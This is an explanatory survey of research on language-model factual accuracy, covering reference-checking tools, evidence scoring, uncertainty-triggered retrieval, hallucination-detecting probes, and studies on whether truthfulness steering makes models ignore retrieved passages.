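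Their remedy, a small program called clibib, takes an identifier, web address or title and fetches the matching record from publishers' and library databases. No language model writes any part of that record. The correction then runs in two stages:

1. The model writes an entry as usual.
2. The program looks up the paper and checks that the titles share enough words. If they do, the model receives both entries, with no search tools, and replaces its own fields with the database's. It keeps its own version only where the database has nothing. If the lookup fails or the titles differ too much, the original entry stands.

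This raised field accuracy from 83.6% to 91.5% and the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. It repaired 52.3% of the wrong fields and damaged 0.8% of the right ones. When GPT-5 and Claude called the program themselves while searching, it repaired 43.4% of the wrong fields and damaged 4.8% of the right ones. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude from this that search and revision should be separate steps.

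However, the comparison isn't quite fair. In the two-stage version, the lookup appears to start from the benchmark's own link or DOI for the paper, whereas a model calling the program had to find the identifier itself. This probably accounts for some of the difference, especially where the model had found the wrong paper. The scoring also checks only the first author's surname. When all surnames had to match, the accuracy of the author field before any correction fell from 90.7% to 79.6%.

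The benchmark's answers also came partly from the same database service as the corrections, which could have inflated the gains. Rao and Callison-Burch checked for this and found the opposite pattern, with the smallest gain in materials science, the one field where they had no other database to check the answers against.

This method would not change the sleep reference. If the program looked up the DOI, it would fetch the record for the bridge paper, find that the titles don't match, and leave the invented entry in place. That is the right choice when the lookup has returned the wrong record, but a citation checker should flag the reference because of the mismatch.

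### Whether the study bears out the claim

A reference can be accurate and still fail to support the sentence that cites it. Gao and colleagues, among others, developed claim checks that can compare a sentence with a passage from the cited paper. But a paper may make a claim that its own evidence doesn't justify. In *VERIRAG*, Mohole, Choi and colleagues (2025) try to judge the evidence as well.

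For each paper related to a claim, a language model decides whether the paper supports the claim, opposes it or is neutral. It also goes through 11 questions about the study's methods, such as whether the sample was large enough, how the authors handled missing data, and whether they adjusted for other possible causes. Each answer counts as 1 (pass), 0.5 (uncertain) or 0 (fail), and the average over the questions that apply is the paper's quality. The system multiplies this by the share of the paper's evidence that is new, so that ten reports of one finding don't count ten times. It then adds up the results for supporting papers (S), opposing papers (R) and neutral papers (N):

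odds = (S + λ) / ((R + λ) · (1 + N)^α)

score = odds / (1 + odds)

The constant λ prevents division by zero, and α sets the penalty for neutral papers. The researchers tuned both on a separate set of claims. Suppose one supporting study has a quality of 0.8 and is entirely new, while another has a quality of 0.5 and is only 40% new. Then S = 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.0. If one opposing study contributes 0.4, there are no neutral papers and λ is 0.1, the odds are (1.0 + 0.1)/(0.4 + 0.1) = 2.2 and the score is 0.69.

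Whether a score of 0.69 is enough depends on the threshold, which the system sets between 0.5 and 0.95 based on how specific and testable the claim is and what standard of evidence it requires. The threshold also rises as more papers become available. If the bridge paper were the only paper available for a claim about sleep, it would count as neutral. S and R would both be zero, so the score would fall below 0.5 and the system would reject the claim.

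Mohole and colleagues tested VERIRAG with Llama 4 Maverick on 100 biomedical claims, many from papers that journals later retracted. They repeated the test with four sets of evidence to imitate a growing literature. VERIRAG's macro F1, the average of its scores for valid and invalid claims, was 0.53 to 0.65, while the best competing method on each set scored 0.40 to 0.53. The competing methods were prompt-based imitations of published systems, so the originals might have done better.

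The margin is less impressive because there were about 20 invalid claims for every valid one. A system that rejected everything would score about 0.49, which matches or beats every competitor on three of the four sets. VERIRAG scored 0.25 to 0.40 on a correlation measure that gives zero to any constant verdict, while no competitor exceeded 0.18. This is some evidence that VERIRAG does more than reject every claim. But the test had only about five valid claims, so one or two different verdicts would change these figures noticeably.

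The audit also depends on what authors write about their own work. It accepted a retracted paper's claim that low oxygen causes inflammation in all types of arterial plaque "as seen in Figure 2B". The paper's text supported the claim, but the figure, which the system cannot read, showed no statistically significant effect in early plaques.

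## Using internal signals to decide when to search

Searching before every answer wastes time when the model can already answer correctly, and it can turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (2025), Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 500 TriviaQA questions. It got 63.6% right without searching and 61.0% when it always searched first. When it searched only if its word probabilities suggested uncertainty, it searched for 22% of the questions and got 65.0% right.

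A system can look for signs of a model's uncertainty in its word probabilities or its activations. CTRLA uses the activations and also steers them toward honesty, making it the closest combination of truthfulness steering and retrieval so far.

### CTRLA, from instruction to rewritten sentence

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRLA*, built their main system on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023. It works in six steps.

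1. Extract two directions. The researchers tell the model to pretend to be an honest person, show it a statement, and record its activations at every word. They do the same with a dishonest person and the same statement, and subtract. At each layer, the honesty direction v is the one along which these differences vary most. Repeating the procedure with "confident" and "unconfident" gives the confidence direction u.
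2. Steer toward honesty. At every new word, the system changes the activation h in layers 5 to 18:

   h′ = h + λ · v

   The strength λ is 0.3.
3. Score the confidence of each word. The dot product h · u is large when the activation points along u. The system averages it over layers 10 to 25:

   confidence = scale(average of h · u) − τ

The scaling removes outliers and normalizes the average using the preceding words, so a word's score depends partly on the rest of the answer. The threshold τ is set to 0.
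4. Decide whether to search. After each sentence, the system searches if any word has a negative score, ignoring function words and words that already appeared in the question or the answer.
5. Form the query. One version deletes the low-confidence new words from the sentence and appends the rest to the user's question. Another has the model write a short question to verify the sentence.
6. Rewrite the sentence with the retrieved passages in the prompt, then move to the next.

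Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a biography of the astrophysicist Eugene Parker. The model first writes that he was born in Chicago to Glenn and Helen. The confidence score drops, so the system searches and finds a passage that gives his birthplace as Houghton, Michigan. It also finds a passage about him joining the University of Chicago in 1955, which may be the source of the mistake. The model then rewrites the sentence with Houghton as the birthplace. If "Chicago" is the low-confidence word, the first kind of query leaves it out, which avoids searching for pages that repeat the error.

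Unlike the truthful directions of Li and colleagues, the honesty direction captures the role the model is playing, not whether a statement is true, because each statement appears under both instructions. The confidence direction has the same weakness, since a model can sound sure without having the relevant information. Liu and colleagues gave the model passages claiming, with varying degrees of certainty, that purple is the primary color between blue and yellow, and its confidence score shifted with the wording. An assertive but false passage could therefore prevent a necessary search.

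The score correctly classified 89 of 100 test questions. Half had no settled answer, and half were ones a nursery school child could answer, such as how many days are in a week. But most searches concern questions between these extremes, which have a definite answer that the model may not have learned.

### What steering adds when search is on

The ablation changes only how CTRLA encourages honesty. PopQA here means 1,399 questions about obscure entities. ASQA has ambiguous questions that need long answers, which are scored on whether they contain the accepted short answers. 2WikiMultihopQA has questions that require combining several facts.

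| | PopQA | ASQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No honesty steering | 58.5% | 36.8% | 34.9% |
| Instruction to be honest | 60.2% | 36.8% | 34.3% |
| Honesty steering | 61.8% | 37.0% | 36.9% |

Steering beats the instruction on all three datasets, but the gain on ASQA is negligible. On PopQA, the instruction alone produces half of the improvement without access to activations.

Retrieval matters much more than steering. Mistral-7B answered 25.7% of the PopQA questions correctly from memory and 51.9% after a single search at the start. CTRLA's searches during writing raised this to 58.5% without steering. Steering added another 3.3 points, less than a tenth of the total gain of about 36 points.

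Even those 3.3 points don't measure truthfulness alone, because steering also changes when the system searches. A model steered toward honesty declines to answer more often. Its confidence score stays high when it declines, so the score would not trigger a search. Liu and colleagues therefore added a component that searches when it detects phrases such as "I don't know". Extra refusals then lead to extra searches, and if the model answers correctly after one, the retrieved passage may be the only reason.

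This component appears to matter more than the steering. With a 2018 copy of Wikipedia as the only source, removing it lowered accuracy from 44.1% to 38.0% on PopQA and from 70.8% to 68.3% on TriviaQA. In the same setting, varying the steering strength, even to zero, changed PopQA accuracy by only about two points. Steering also did little to improve recall without search. Across 45 choices of layers to steer, TriviaQA accuracy ranged from roughly 50% to 55%, while the unsteered model scored 53.8%.

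A user benefits as much from a well-timed search as from better recall. But if steering helps mainly by making the model admit ignorance, a developer might get much of the benefit from a prompt that encourages refusals and a rule that turns each refusal into a search. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to give the steered and unsteered models the same passages, or at least report how often each version searched. They did neither in the ablation. They also didn't run PopQA with steering but without search, which is necessary to test whether the gains from steering and search add together.

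### Other ways to decide

FLARE, a method from 2023, uses output probability. It searches whenever the model gives a new word a probability below a set threshold. Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, argue that an uncertain word matters only if later words depend on it. Their score multiplies two quantities:

need for search = entropy at the word × largest attention it receives from any later word

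DRAGIN scores each word by multiplying its entropy by the largest attention weight it receives from any later word, and searches when the score exceeds a threshold. Entropy, −Σ p(w) log p(w), is high when the model spreads its probability over many words. Function words score zero. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and two words both have an entropy of 2. A word whose largest attention weight is 0.4 scores 0.8 and triggers a search, while one whose largest weight is 0.1 scores 0.2 and does not. After a trigger, DRAGIN cuts the answer off at that word, builds a query from the earlier words to which the model attended most, and continues with the new passages in the prompt.

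*SeaKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) uses the spread of a model's activations to decide when to search. The model writes the next step of its answer 20 times, and SeaKR records a middle-layer activation at the end of each version. When the model's uncertainty is low, the 20 activations should be similar. SeaKR measures their spread with the determinant of the matrix of their dot products. For two activations of length one with cosine similarity c, this is 1 − c², which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are perpendicular. SeaKR searches when the spread is too large, then keeps whichever of three retrieved passages reduces it most.

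In one of their examples, the question is whether the filmmaker Alejandro Jodorowsky lived longer than the director Philip Saville. The model wrote that Jodorowsky was born on 7 July 1929, and the spread was large enough to trigger a search. The top result was an interview about film funding. The second result reduced the spread most, and it gave the correct date, 17 February.

Liu and colleagues compared CTRLA with published results for these systems on Llama-2-7B-Chat. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the model scored 14.6% without search, 14.3% with FLARE, 22.0% with DRAGIN, 30.2% with SeaKR and 34.3% with CTRLA. The order was the same on HotpotQA, another set of multi-step questions. The number of searches did not follow this order. FLARE searched about once per question on each dataset and DRAGIN about three times. The Mistral version of CTRLA searched 2.0 times per question on 2WikiMultihopQA and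 3.3 times on HotpotQA.

These differences can't be credited to the trigger alone, because the systems also differ in how they write queries, choose passages and handle refusals. Su and colleagues tested timing separately on IIRC, a reading comprehension dataset, by giving every method the same kind of query. With Llama-2-13B-Chat, DRAGIN's timing scored 18.7%, searching after every sentence 17.1%, and FLARE's timing 12.8%. A single search before the answer scored higher than all three, at 19.6%. On HotpotQA, they kept DRAGIN's timing and replaced its query with the last sentence, and accuracy fell from 31.4% to 25.5%. In CTRLA, changing the search engine could also shift PopQA accuracy by six points.

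Yao and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether choosing when to search improves accuracy. They let SeaKR search at every step and kept everything else the same. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, 0.6 on HotpotQA and 0.2 on Natural Questions. Each test had 500 questions, so the drops equal 12, 3 and 1 questions. When they replaced the measure of spread with an ordinary entropy score from the model's output, accuracy fell by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

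### A simple trigger against the complex ones

Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran many of these systems, but not CTRLA, on Llama 3.1 8B with the same search engine. They also tried simple triggers in which the model answers once from memory and searches only if the answer looks uncertain. The last row shows the trigger that uses the highest entropy of any word in that answer, with a cutoff learned from training questions.

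| Trigger | Natural Questions: correct | Searches | 2WikiMultihopQA: correct | Searches | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6% | 0 | 31.8% | 0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Always search once | 49.6% | 1.00 | 37.4% | 1.00 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| FLARE | 45.0% | 2.07 | 42.4% | 2.85 | 3.1 / 3.9 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0% | 2.24 | 45.6% | 2.92 | 4.5 / 5.8 |
| SeaKR | 40.6% | 1.00 | 39.8% | 2.44 | 14.6 / 12.3 |
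| Highest entropy | 50.6% | 0.73 | 37.6% | 0.95 | 1.7 / 2.0 |

The last column gives the average number of times each system calls the model per question, first for Natural Questions and then for 2WikiMultihopQA.

On Natural Questions, the simple trigger was the most accurate method and used the fewest searches of any method that searched. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it was much less accurate than DRAGIN, but it can search only once, which is a disadvantage on questions that combine several facts. A system that searched at every reasoning step scored 45.4% on the same dataset, with 4.4 searches per question. DRAGIN's trigger used about a third fewer searches than that system without losing accuracy, but its advantage over the simple trigger probably comes from searching repeatedly.

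DRAGIN's signal also poorly predicted whether the model could answer from memory. SeaKR's signal predicted this well on simple questions, but the system gained nothing from it on Natural Questions because its threshold triggered exactly one search for every question. SeaKR still scored below the model without search.

Searches can also come too late. *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG* (2025) shows cases in which DRAGIN searched only after the model had written several wrong words, or never searched at all. The paper proposes tracking how entropy changes from word to word instead of waiting for one sufficiently uncertain word. Its examples are selected and come from work on a competing method, so they show how DRAGIN can fail but not how often it does.

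### Training the decision into the model

All of these systems need extra code to monitor the model as it writes. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead uses internal signals only during training, to teach the model when to search. The method trains Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. The model tries each question several times and learns from the attempts that earn the most reward.

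Rewarding only correct answers would not discourage the model from searching needlessly or encourage it to use what it finds. Search-G1 therefore trains two probes. One reads the activation at the end of the prompt and predicts b, the chance that the model can answer without searching. The other reads the activation at the final answer and predicts d, the chance that the answer would change if the retrieved passages were removed. The researchers get training labels for b by having the model answer with search disabled, and for d by deleting the passages from finished attempts and checking whether the answer changes.

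A wrong answer always earns less than a right one. For right answers, the rewards are

without search: 1 + α · b

with search: 1 + λ · d · (1 − b) − η

where α and λ are weights, and the penalty η applies only if the model searched more than once. Suppose both weights are 0.5, d is 0.8 and the model searches at most once. If b is 0.9, a direct answer earns 1.45 and a searched one 1.04. If b is 0.1, a direct answer earns 1.05 and a searched one 1.36. The model thus learns to search mainly for what it doesn't know.

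The table shows results on Natural Questions.

| Training signal | 3B: correct | Searches | 7B: correct | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only prompted to search | 25.0% | 2.2 | 35.2% | 2.2 |
| Correct answers, with a bonus for not searching | 35.2% | 3.3 | 41.7% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 judges use of evidence | 40.2% | 3.2 | 47.0% | 3.0 |
| Certainty from memory and quality of results | 43.1% | 2.2 | 49.0% | 2.1 |
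| Search-G1 | 45.3% | 2.1 | 51.2% | 1.9 |

Search-G1 was about 10 points more accurate than training on correctness and used about a third fewer searches. But its lead over the best competing method was under two points at either size, and the confidence intervals include zero. On 600 shared questions, human judges rated 36.0% of Search-G1's answers both correct and supported by evidence, compared with 35.5% for the method that used a GPT-5 judge. Matching that method is still a practical achievement, because Search-G1 replaces an expensive external judge with two small probes.

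The probes go out of date as training changes the model. When Cheng and colleagues did not refit them, the probe for b fell to chance (a score of 0.5) after 150 updates. Refitting both probes every 25 updates kept the scores at about 0.8 for b and 0.9 for d. A developer who fits a probe once and then updates the model is likely to have the same problem.

The outdated probes lowered accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA by only about one point, though the number of searches rose by about 14%. Randomly shuffling the scores that gate the reward for using evidence lowered accuracy more, by around three points. One possible explanation is that the probes help most early in training, while they are still accurate. Removing the penalty for repeated searches made the model search more and also lowered accuracy by about three points.

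### Flagging doubtful names in long answers

In a long answer, a system also has to decide which of many details to check. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them. To get labels, they had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web for each name, date and citation in thousands of long answers and mark whether it found support. The basic probe reads one late layer and adds almost no computation. A stronger version also slightly retrains the model's earlier layers.

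These results for Llama 3.3 70B show how many invented items each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones.

| Detector | LongFact, general topics | HealthBench, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each word | 30% | 24% |
| Disagreement in meaning between repeated answers | 39% | 26% |
| Basic probe | 65% | 65% |
| Probe with retraining | 72% | 71% |

The probes have a large advantage over output confidence here, whereas Roy and colleagues found that confidence beat their probes on short trivia answers. Answer length may explain part of the difference. In this study too, entropy did better than the basic probe on short TriviaQA answers from Llama 3.1 8B, though the probe did better on the 70B model. In a long answer, high entropy can mean only that the model could phrase the next sentence in many ways. Probes trained only on short answers also did much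 worse on long ones.

Obeso and colleagues used the flags to make the model stop and decline to answer. On SimpleQA, this raised accuracy among answered questions, but meaningfully reducing hallucinations required giving up about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical. Looking up the flagged items would waste less, because a false alarm would lead to an unnecessary search instead of the loss of a correct answer.

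If an answer contains 100 names, dates and citations, of which 20 are invented, the stronger probe would flag about 14 of the 20 and 8 of the other 80, at the rates in the table's first column. A claim checker would then have 22 items to look up instead of 100, but it would miss the other 6 inventions. That may be acceptable for a chat about films but not for a reference list, where looking up every item takes little effort.

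These rates are measured against imperfect labels. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labeling procedure caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. The probes also target invented items rather than false relations between real ones, so they might catch a made-up paper but aren't designed to catch a real paper cited for something it does not show.

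Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, have Gemma 3 12B act on such flags. One probe marks where each checkable item begins and ends, and another estimates the probability that it is hallucinated. When that probability is high, the model decides in a separate prompt whether to keep, retract or correct the item. During training, two more probes grade the retractions and corrections, and the model learns from those grades. In use, the model writes 32 candidate responses to each flag and keeps the one the probes score highest.

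The full system reduced hallucinations by 58% compared with the original model. Prasad and colleagues attribute 10 points of this to the trained model making fewer errors initially, 13 to resolving flagged items, and 35 to inserting each retraction or correction into the answer while the model was still writing. The largest part therefore comes from what the model writes after a correction. Without insertion, the reduction was 31%, and the untrained model with probes and insertion did about as well.

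The method uses web search only in training, when Gemini 2.5 Pro checks the items that supply labels for the probes. In use, Gemma corrects itself from memory. The 58% includes successful retractions as well as corrections. Sending the flagged items to a search engine could supply names that Gemma never learned, but neither Prasad and colleagues nor Obeso and colleagues test this.

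## When internal corrections make a model ignore its evidence

Retrieval helps only if the model uses the retrieved text. Steering and layer contrast are meant to bring out what a model learned in training, and a model that relies more on that training might give less weight to a passage that contradicts it. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* that this happens, and that models lose more faithfulness to the prompt than they gain in factual accuracy. If they are right, internal corrections would undermine retrieval where it is needed most, when what the model learned is wrong or out of date.

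### Five methods and their effect on factual accuracy

Bi and colleagues tested five methods, including DoLa and Inference-Time Intervention, on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, open-weight models from 2023.

A third, TruthX, is a steering method from 2024. A small trained network compresses each activation into two codes, one for meaning and one for truthfulness. TruthX shifts the truthfulness code in the direction from false answers to true ones, then converts the result back into a change to the activation. It edits the outputs of both attention and the feed-forward network in a layer, while Inference-Time Intervention edits only attention heads.

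The remaining two methods compare the word scores of two models instead of two layers. Contrastive decoding subtracts the 7B model's scores from the 13B model's. Induced contrast (ICD) subtracts the scores of a 7B model trained to hallucinate.

The table shows factual accuracy. "One right option" is the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model rates the single right answer highest, and "weight on true answers" is the share of probability it gives to all true answers. The last two columns come from FActScore.

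| Model | Method | One right option | Weight on true answers | Facts supported | Prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 37.6% | 54.6% | 63.8% | 37.5% |
| | DoLa | 32.9% | 60.8% | 61.3% | 40.7% |
| | Inference-Time Intervention | 37.0% | 54.7% | 62.4% | 41.9% |
| | ICD | 46.3% | 69.1% | 66.3% | 36.1% |
| | TruthX | 54.2% | 73.9% | 65.3% | 40.6% |
| 13B | None | 37.7% | 55.6% | 52.5% | 77.0% |
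| | DoLa | 37.3% | 61.8% | 59.8% | 55.8% |
| | Inference-Time Intervention | 38.9% | 53.4% | 55.3% | 78.9% |
| | ICD | 45.6% | 67.5% | 59.5% | 46.9% |
| | Contrastive decoding | 28.2% | 54.9% | 53.5% | 74.2% |

Only TruthX and ICD clearly improved both TruthfulQA scores. DoLa improved the weight on true answers, but Chuang and colleagues had inflated this measure by leaving out the conversion to probabilities. Bi and colleagues say they followed the settings of earlier studies, so part of DoLa's gain may come from the same omission.

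In long answers, no method changed the 7B model's share of supported facts by more than 2.5 points. DoLa and ICD raised the 13B model's share by about 7 points, but the model also answered far fewer prompts and may have skipped those it was least likely to answer accurately.

### Questions with edited facts

To measure how well the models use their prompts, Bi and colleagues used MQuAKE, a set of multi-step questions that come with false "edits" to well-known facts. One question asks for the official language of the country where the spouse of the creator of the wrestling show *WWE Velocity* is a citizen. The prompt contains the edits that Stan Lee created the show and that the official language of the United States is German. The model has to accept both edits, recall that Lee's wife Joan was an American citizen, and answer "German". Several worked examples at the start of the prompt show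 the model that it should accept the edits.

The table shows accuracy with five worked examples and with MeLLo. In MeLLo, the model splits the question into steps, answers each one, and checks each answer against a retrieved edit.

| Method | 7B, five examples | 13B, five examples | 7B, MeLLo | 13B, MeLLo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 84.5% | 54.5% | 63.8% |
| DoLa | 63.7% | 67.7% | 39.4% | 35.6% |
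| Inference-Time Intervention | 62.2% | 69.8% | 31.5% | 34.5% |
| ICD | 61.7% | 66.2% | 29.8% | 39.5% |
| Contrastive decoding | – | 62.6% | – | 38.6% |
| TruthX | 32.5% | – | 22.6% | – |

With five examples, DoLa lowered the 7B model's accuracy by 15.0 percentage points, Inference-Time Intervention by 16.5, ICD by 17.0 and TruthX by 46.2, about three times as much as the others. The paper's table gives 58.8 for TruthX because it lists a relative fall for that method and percentage points for the rest. TruthX's largest fall, with ten examples and written reasoning, was from 82.5% to 26.5%, which is 56 points or 67.9% in relative terms. The abstract gives 69.7%.

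With five examples, the 13B model lost 15 to 22 points. With MeLLo, the 7B model lost 15 to 32 points and the 13B model lost 24 to 29. Every method lowered accuracy in every setting where Bi and colleagues tested it, even if it had barely improved factual accuracy.

### Two proposed causes

Bi and colleagues offer two analyses to explain these falls. In one, they took 2,000 questions and found the word at which the edited answer and the remembered answer diverge. For "United States" and "United Kingdom", that is the second word. They compared the probabilities of the two candidates at that point. In the unmodified 7B model, the word from the edited answer led by 34 points on average. DoLa, ICD and Inference-Time Intervention cut this lead to between 8 and 24 points, and with TruthX the word from the remembered answer led by 8. In the 13B model, the lead fell from 41 points to between 7 and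 15.

This shows where the change occurs but doesn't really explain it, because a model that writes the edited answer less often has almost always given it a lower probability.

In the other analysis, they recorded the 7B model's activations at those words before and after adding the edit to the prompt. Adding the edit spread the activations out and moved them away from where they had been. The activations moved less with Inference-Time Intervention, and with TruthX they stayed close to their original range. This fits with steering holding the model near its remembered answer. But the comparison relies on t-SNE, which reduces each activation from 4,096 numbers to two for plotting. t-SNE mainly preserves which points are neighbors, so the size of a cloud of points and the distance between two clouds are unreliable measures.

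The original DoLa paper suggests a more specific mechanism. Predictions for copied phrases settle in earlier layers than predictions for recalled names and dates, and DoLa raises the scores of tokens whose probability grows in later layers. It may therefore give a recalled name an advantage over a copied one whenever both pass its plausibility threshold. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

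The direction used in Inference-Time Intervention may also stop pointing toward truth when the prompt includes a passage. Li and colleagues estimated it from questions and answers without any documents. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that truthful directions change when the prompt includes context, and that they change differently when the context contradicts the model's memory.

### What a false edit can and cannot test

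Every edit in this experiment contradicts reality. Other prompts state that Italy is in Oceania or that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *Hamlet*. Inference-Time Intervention pushes activations away from those typical of false statements, so a steered model that rejects such an edit is arguably doing what its developers wanted. The corrected models follow their prompts less, but the experiment does not show that they give fewer true answers when the prompt is right.

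The worked examples show the model that it should accept the edits, so rejecting them is still a failure to follow instructions. That failure wouldn't bother a user who wants to know which language Americans actually speak.

The scoring makes the results harder to interpret. Bi and colleagues sort unfaithful answers into those that ignore the edit, deny it, or break the format of the examples. Their example of a broken format is an answer that gives "German, based on the provided context" and then warns that this is incorrect. Many users would prefer that answer to "German" alone. They do not report how many of the lost points come from each kind of unfaithful answer.

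General damage to the model could also lower the scores. The unmodified 7B model scored 68.5% with three examples and 81.3% with ten, so following the examples is a large part of the task. A method that makes the model worse at this would lower its accuracy even if it did not change how much the model relies on its memory. One of the ten examples wrongly gives "Ottawa" as the name of a continent, but this error was the same for every method.

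The paper's appendix partly supports the general explanation. Bi and colleagues also tested three versions of each model with extra training for honesty or factual accuracy. Two of the three had learned to decline when they lacked knowledge. With five examples, the 7B versions scored 22 to 33 points below the unmodified model, and the 13B versions scored 31 to 40 points below theirs. These losses were larger than those caused by DoLa or Inference-Time Intervention. Teaching a model to admit ignorance would not obviously make it trust its memory more, so something else probably contributes to the losses.

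Bi and colleagues also tested only one setting for each method. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024) reports that, for Llama 2 7B, TruthX worked best on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which come without passages, when it edited ten layers at a strength of 4.5. A lower strength might keep some of the benefit and do less harm when there is a passage to read.

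### The same methods with correct passages

A fair test would start with questions a model gets wrong from memory, because its information is outdated or it never learned the fact. Researchers would pair each question with a correct passage, a wrong one, an irrelevant one and none at all, and run every version with and without the internal method. They could count separately how often the method stops the model from accepting a correction and how often it stops the model from accepting an error. Including questions the model already gets right would show whether the method also keeps bad passages from changing correct answers.

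*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) introduces GRACE, a benchmark that provides most of what the full test needs. GRACE keeps a question fixed and changes only the facts supplied with it, which can be right, incomplete, wrong or contradictory. The paper uses it to test methods for settling conflicts between memory and context, but does not include DoLa, Inference-Time Intervention or TruthX. No one appears to have run the full test on these three.

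The closest available evidence comes from *DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which used DoLa and Inference-Time Intervention as baselines for its own method. The paper tested Llama 3 Instruct models on Natural Questions with a correct passage, with a passage in which another name replaces the answer, and with no passage. When the passage is altered, an answer counts as right if it matches the passage.

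| Model | Method | Correct passage | Altered passage | No passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 69.7% | 60.6% | 29.0% |
| | DoLa, upper layers | 69.5% | 61.0% | 29.2% |
| | Inference-Time Intervention | 56.2% | 51.1% | 22.1% |
| 70B | None | 71.1% | 76.1% | 40.1% |
| | DoLa, upper layers | 70.4% | 75.3% | 39.6% |
| | Inference-Time Intervention | 71.9% | 74.8% | 38.6% |
| | Contrastive decoding | 65.8% | 68.4% | 36.2% |

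DoLa changed almost nothing, and contrasting the lower layers had even less effect. The 8B model was right far more often with the correct passage than without it, so the passages must have supplied or corrected many answers, and DoLa did not prevent this. Da Silva and colleagues found that DoLa hardly improves Llama 3 on multiple-choice tests, so it may be mostly harmless here because it has little effect of any kind.

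Inference-Time Intervention hurt the 8B model, and the damage looks general. Accuracy with a correct passage fell by 13.5 points, a relative drop of 19%, while accuracy without a passage had a relative drop of 24%. A shift from relying on the passage to relying on memory would not explain why answers from memory also got worse. The model also followed fewer instructions in an unrelated test (52% of prompts, down from 70%). The main exception was TruthfulQA, the source of the steering directions, where the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 45% to 66%.

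Steering hurt long answers the most. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, it lowered the 8B model's score from 69.8% to 38.3% when the model had correct passages and wrote out its reasoning. The 70B model scored 74.3% with steering and 74.4% without it.

Contrastive decoding comes closest to the pattern that Bi and colleagues warn about. It raised the 70B model's combined TruthfulQA score from 66% to 76%, but lowered accuracy with correct passages by 5.3 points and agreement with altered passages by 7.7 points. However, it also lowered accuracy when the model answered from memory.

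*LFD* (2025) also tested DoLa on Llama 2 7B, using prompts that combined ordinary retrieved documents with passages known to contain the answer. Compared with always picking the most probable word, DoLa scored 0.6 points higher on Natural Questions, 2.4 lower on HotpotQA and 3.5 lower on 2WikiMultihopQA. So DoLa may lower scores on multi-step questions even when the evidence is right, but by much less than the 15-point drop on false edits.

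These studies don't separate questions the model confidently answers wrong from memory from questions it can't answer. So they don't show what happens in the case that matters most for retrieval, when a passage correctly updates an answer the model gives with high confidence. Gema and colleagues also didn't test TruthX, which caused by far the largest drop on MQuAKE. The evidence of danger is strongest for older models and false edits. Anyone who plans to combine TruthX with retrieval should first test it on correct passages.

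Steering does not always make a model ignore its prompt. Zhan and colleagues report that a model steered with REAL, their method for choosing which attention heads to steer, was more accurate on MQuAKE than the unsteered model.

### Right answers lost to wrong documents

There is good evidence that models are too easily persuaded by the prompt, so greater resistance to it would be an advantage. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They altered the answer in the document by varying amounts. The table covers only cases in which either the model's memory or the document was right, but not both.

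| Model | Memory right: followed the wrong document | Document right: kept the wrong memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.9% | 4.1% |

All six models were far more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one from a document than to keep a wrong answer despite a correct document. The test contains an unrealistically large share of altered documents, so the results don't show how often either error happens in practice.

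Models adopted small errors in a document more often than large ones. GPT-4o answered from memory that the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation was 20 mg. It changed its answer to match a document that gave 30 mg, and did the same when the dose in the document was altered to 45 mg. When the altered dose was 3, 12 or 300 mg, it kept its answer of 20 mg. Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their original answer. For each 10-point rise in confidence, the rate fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the topic.

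Wu and colleagues used this to build a correction. They ranked the model's confidence in its answer with the document against its usual confidence when given documents, did the same for its answer without the document, and kept the answer that ranked higher. For GPT-4o, this cut the rate of following a wrong document from 61% to 21%, but raised the rate of keeping a wrong answer from memory from 4% to 17%. The paper's summary figures for these errors are half as large because they divide by the wrong-document and wrong-memory cases combined. With equal numbers of each, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%.

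Newer models still have this weakness. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on 1,827 questions about events from before its training data ended. It answered about 78% correctly from memory. When the prompt included a false passage, it adopted the false answer 42.7% of the time, even though the instructions told it to settle conflicts in favor of the answer it believed. On events after its training data ended, it adopted the false answer 92.0% of the time. Methods that strengthen memory can't do much about these later errors, because the model has little knowledge of the events to set against the passage.

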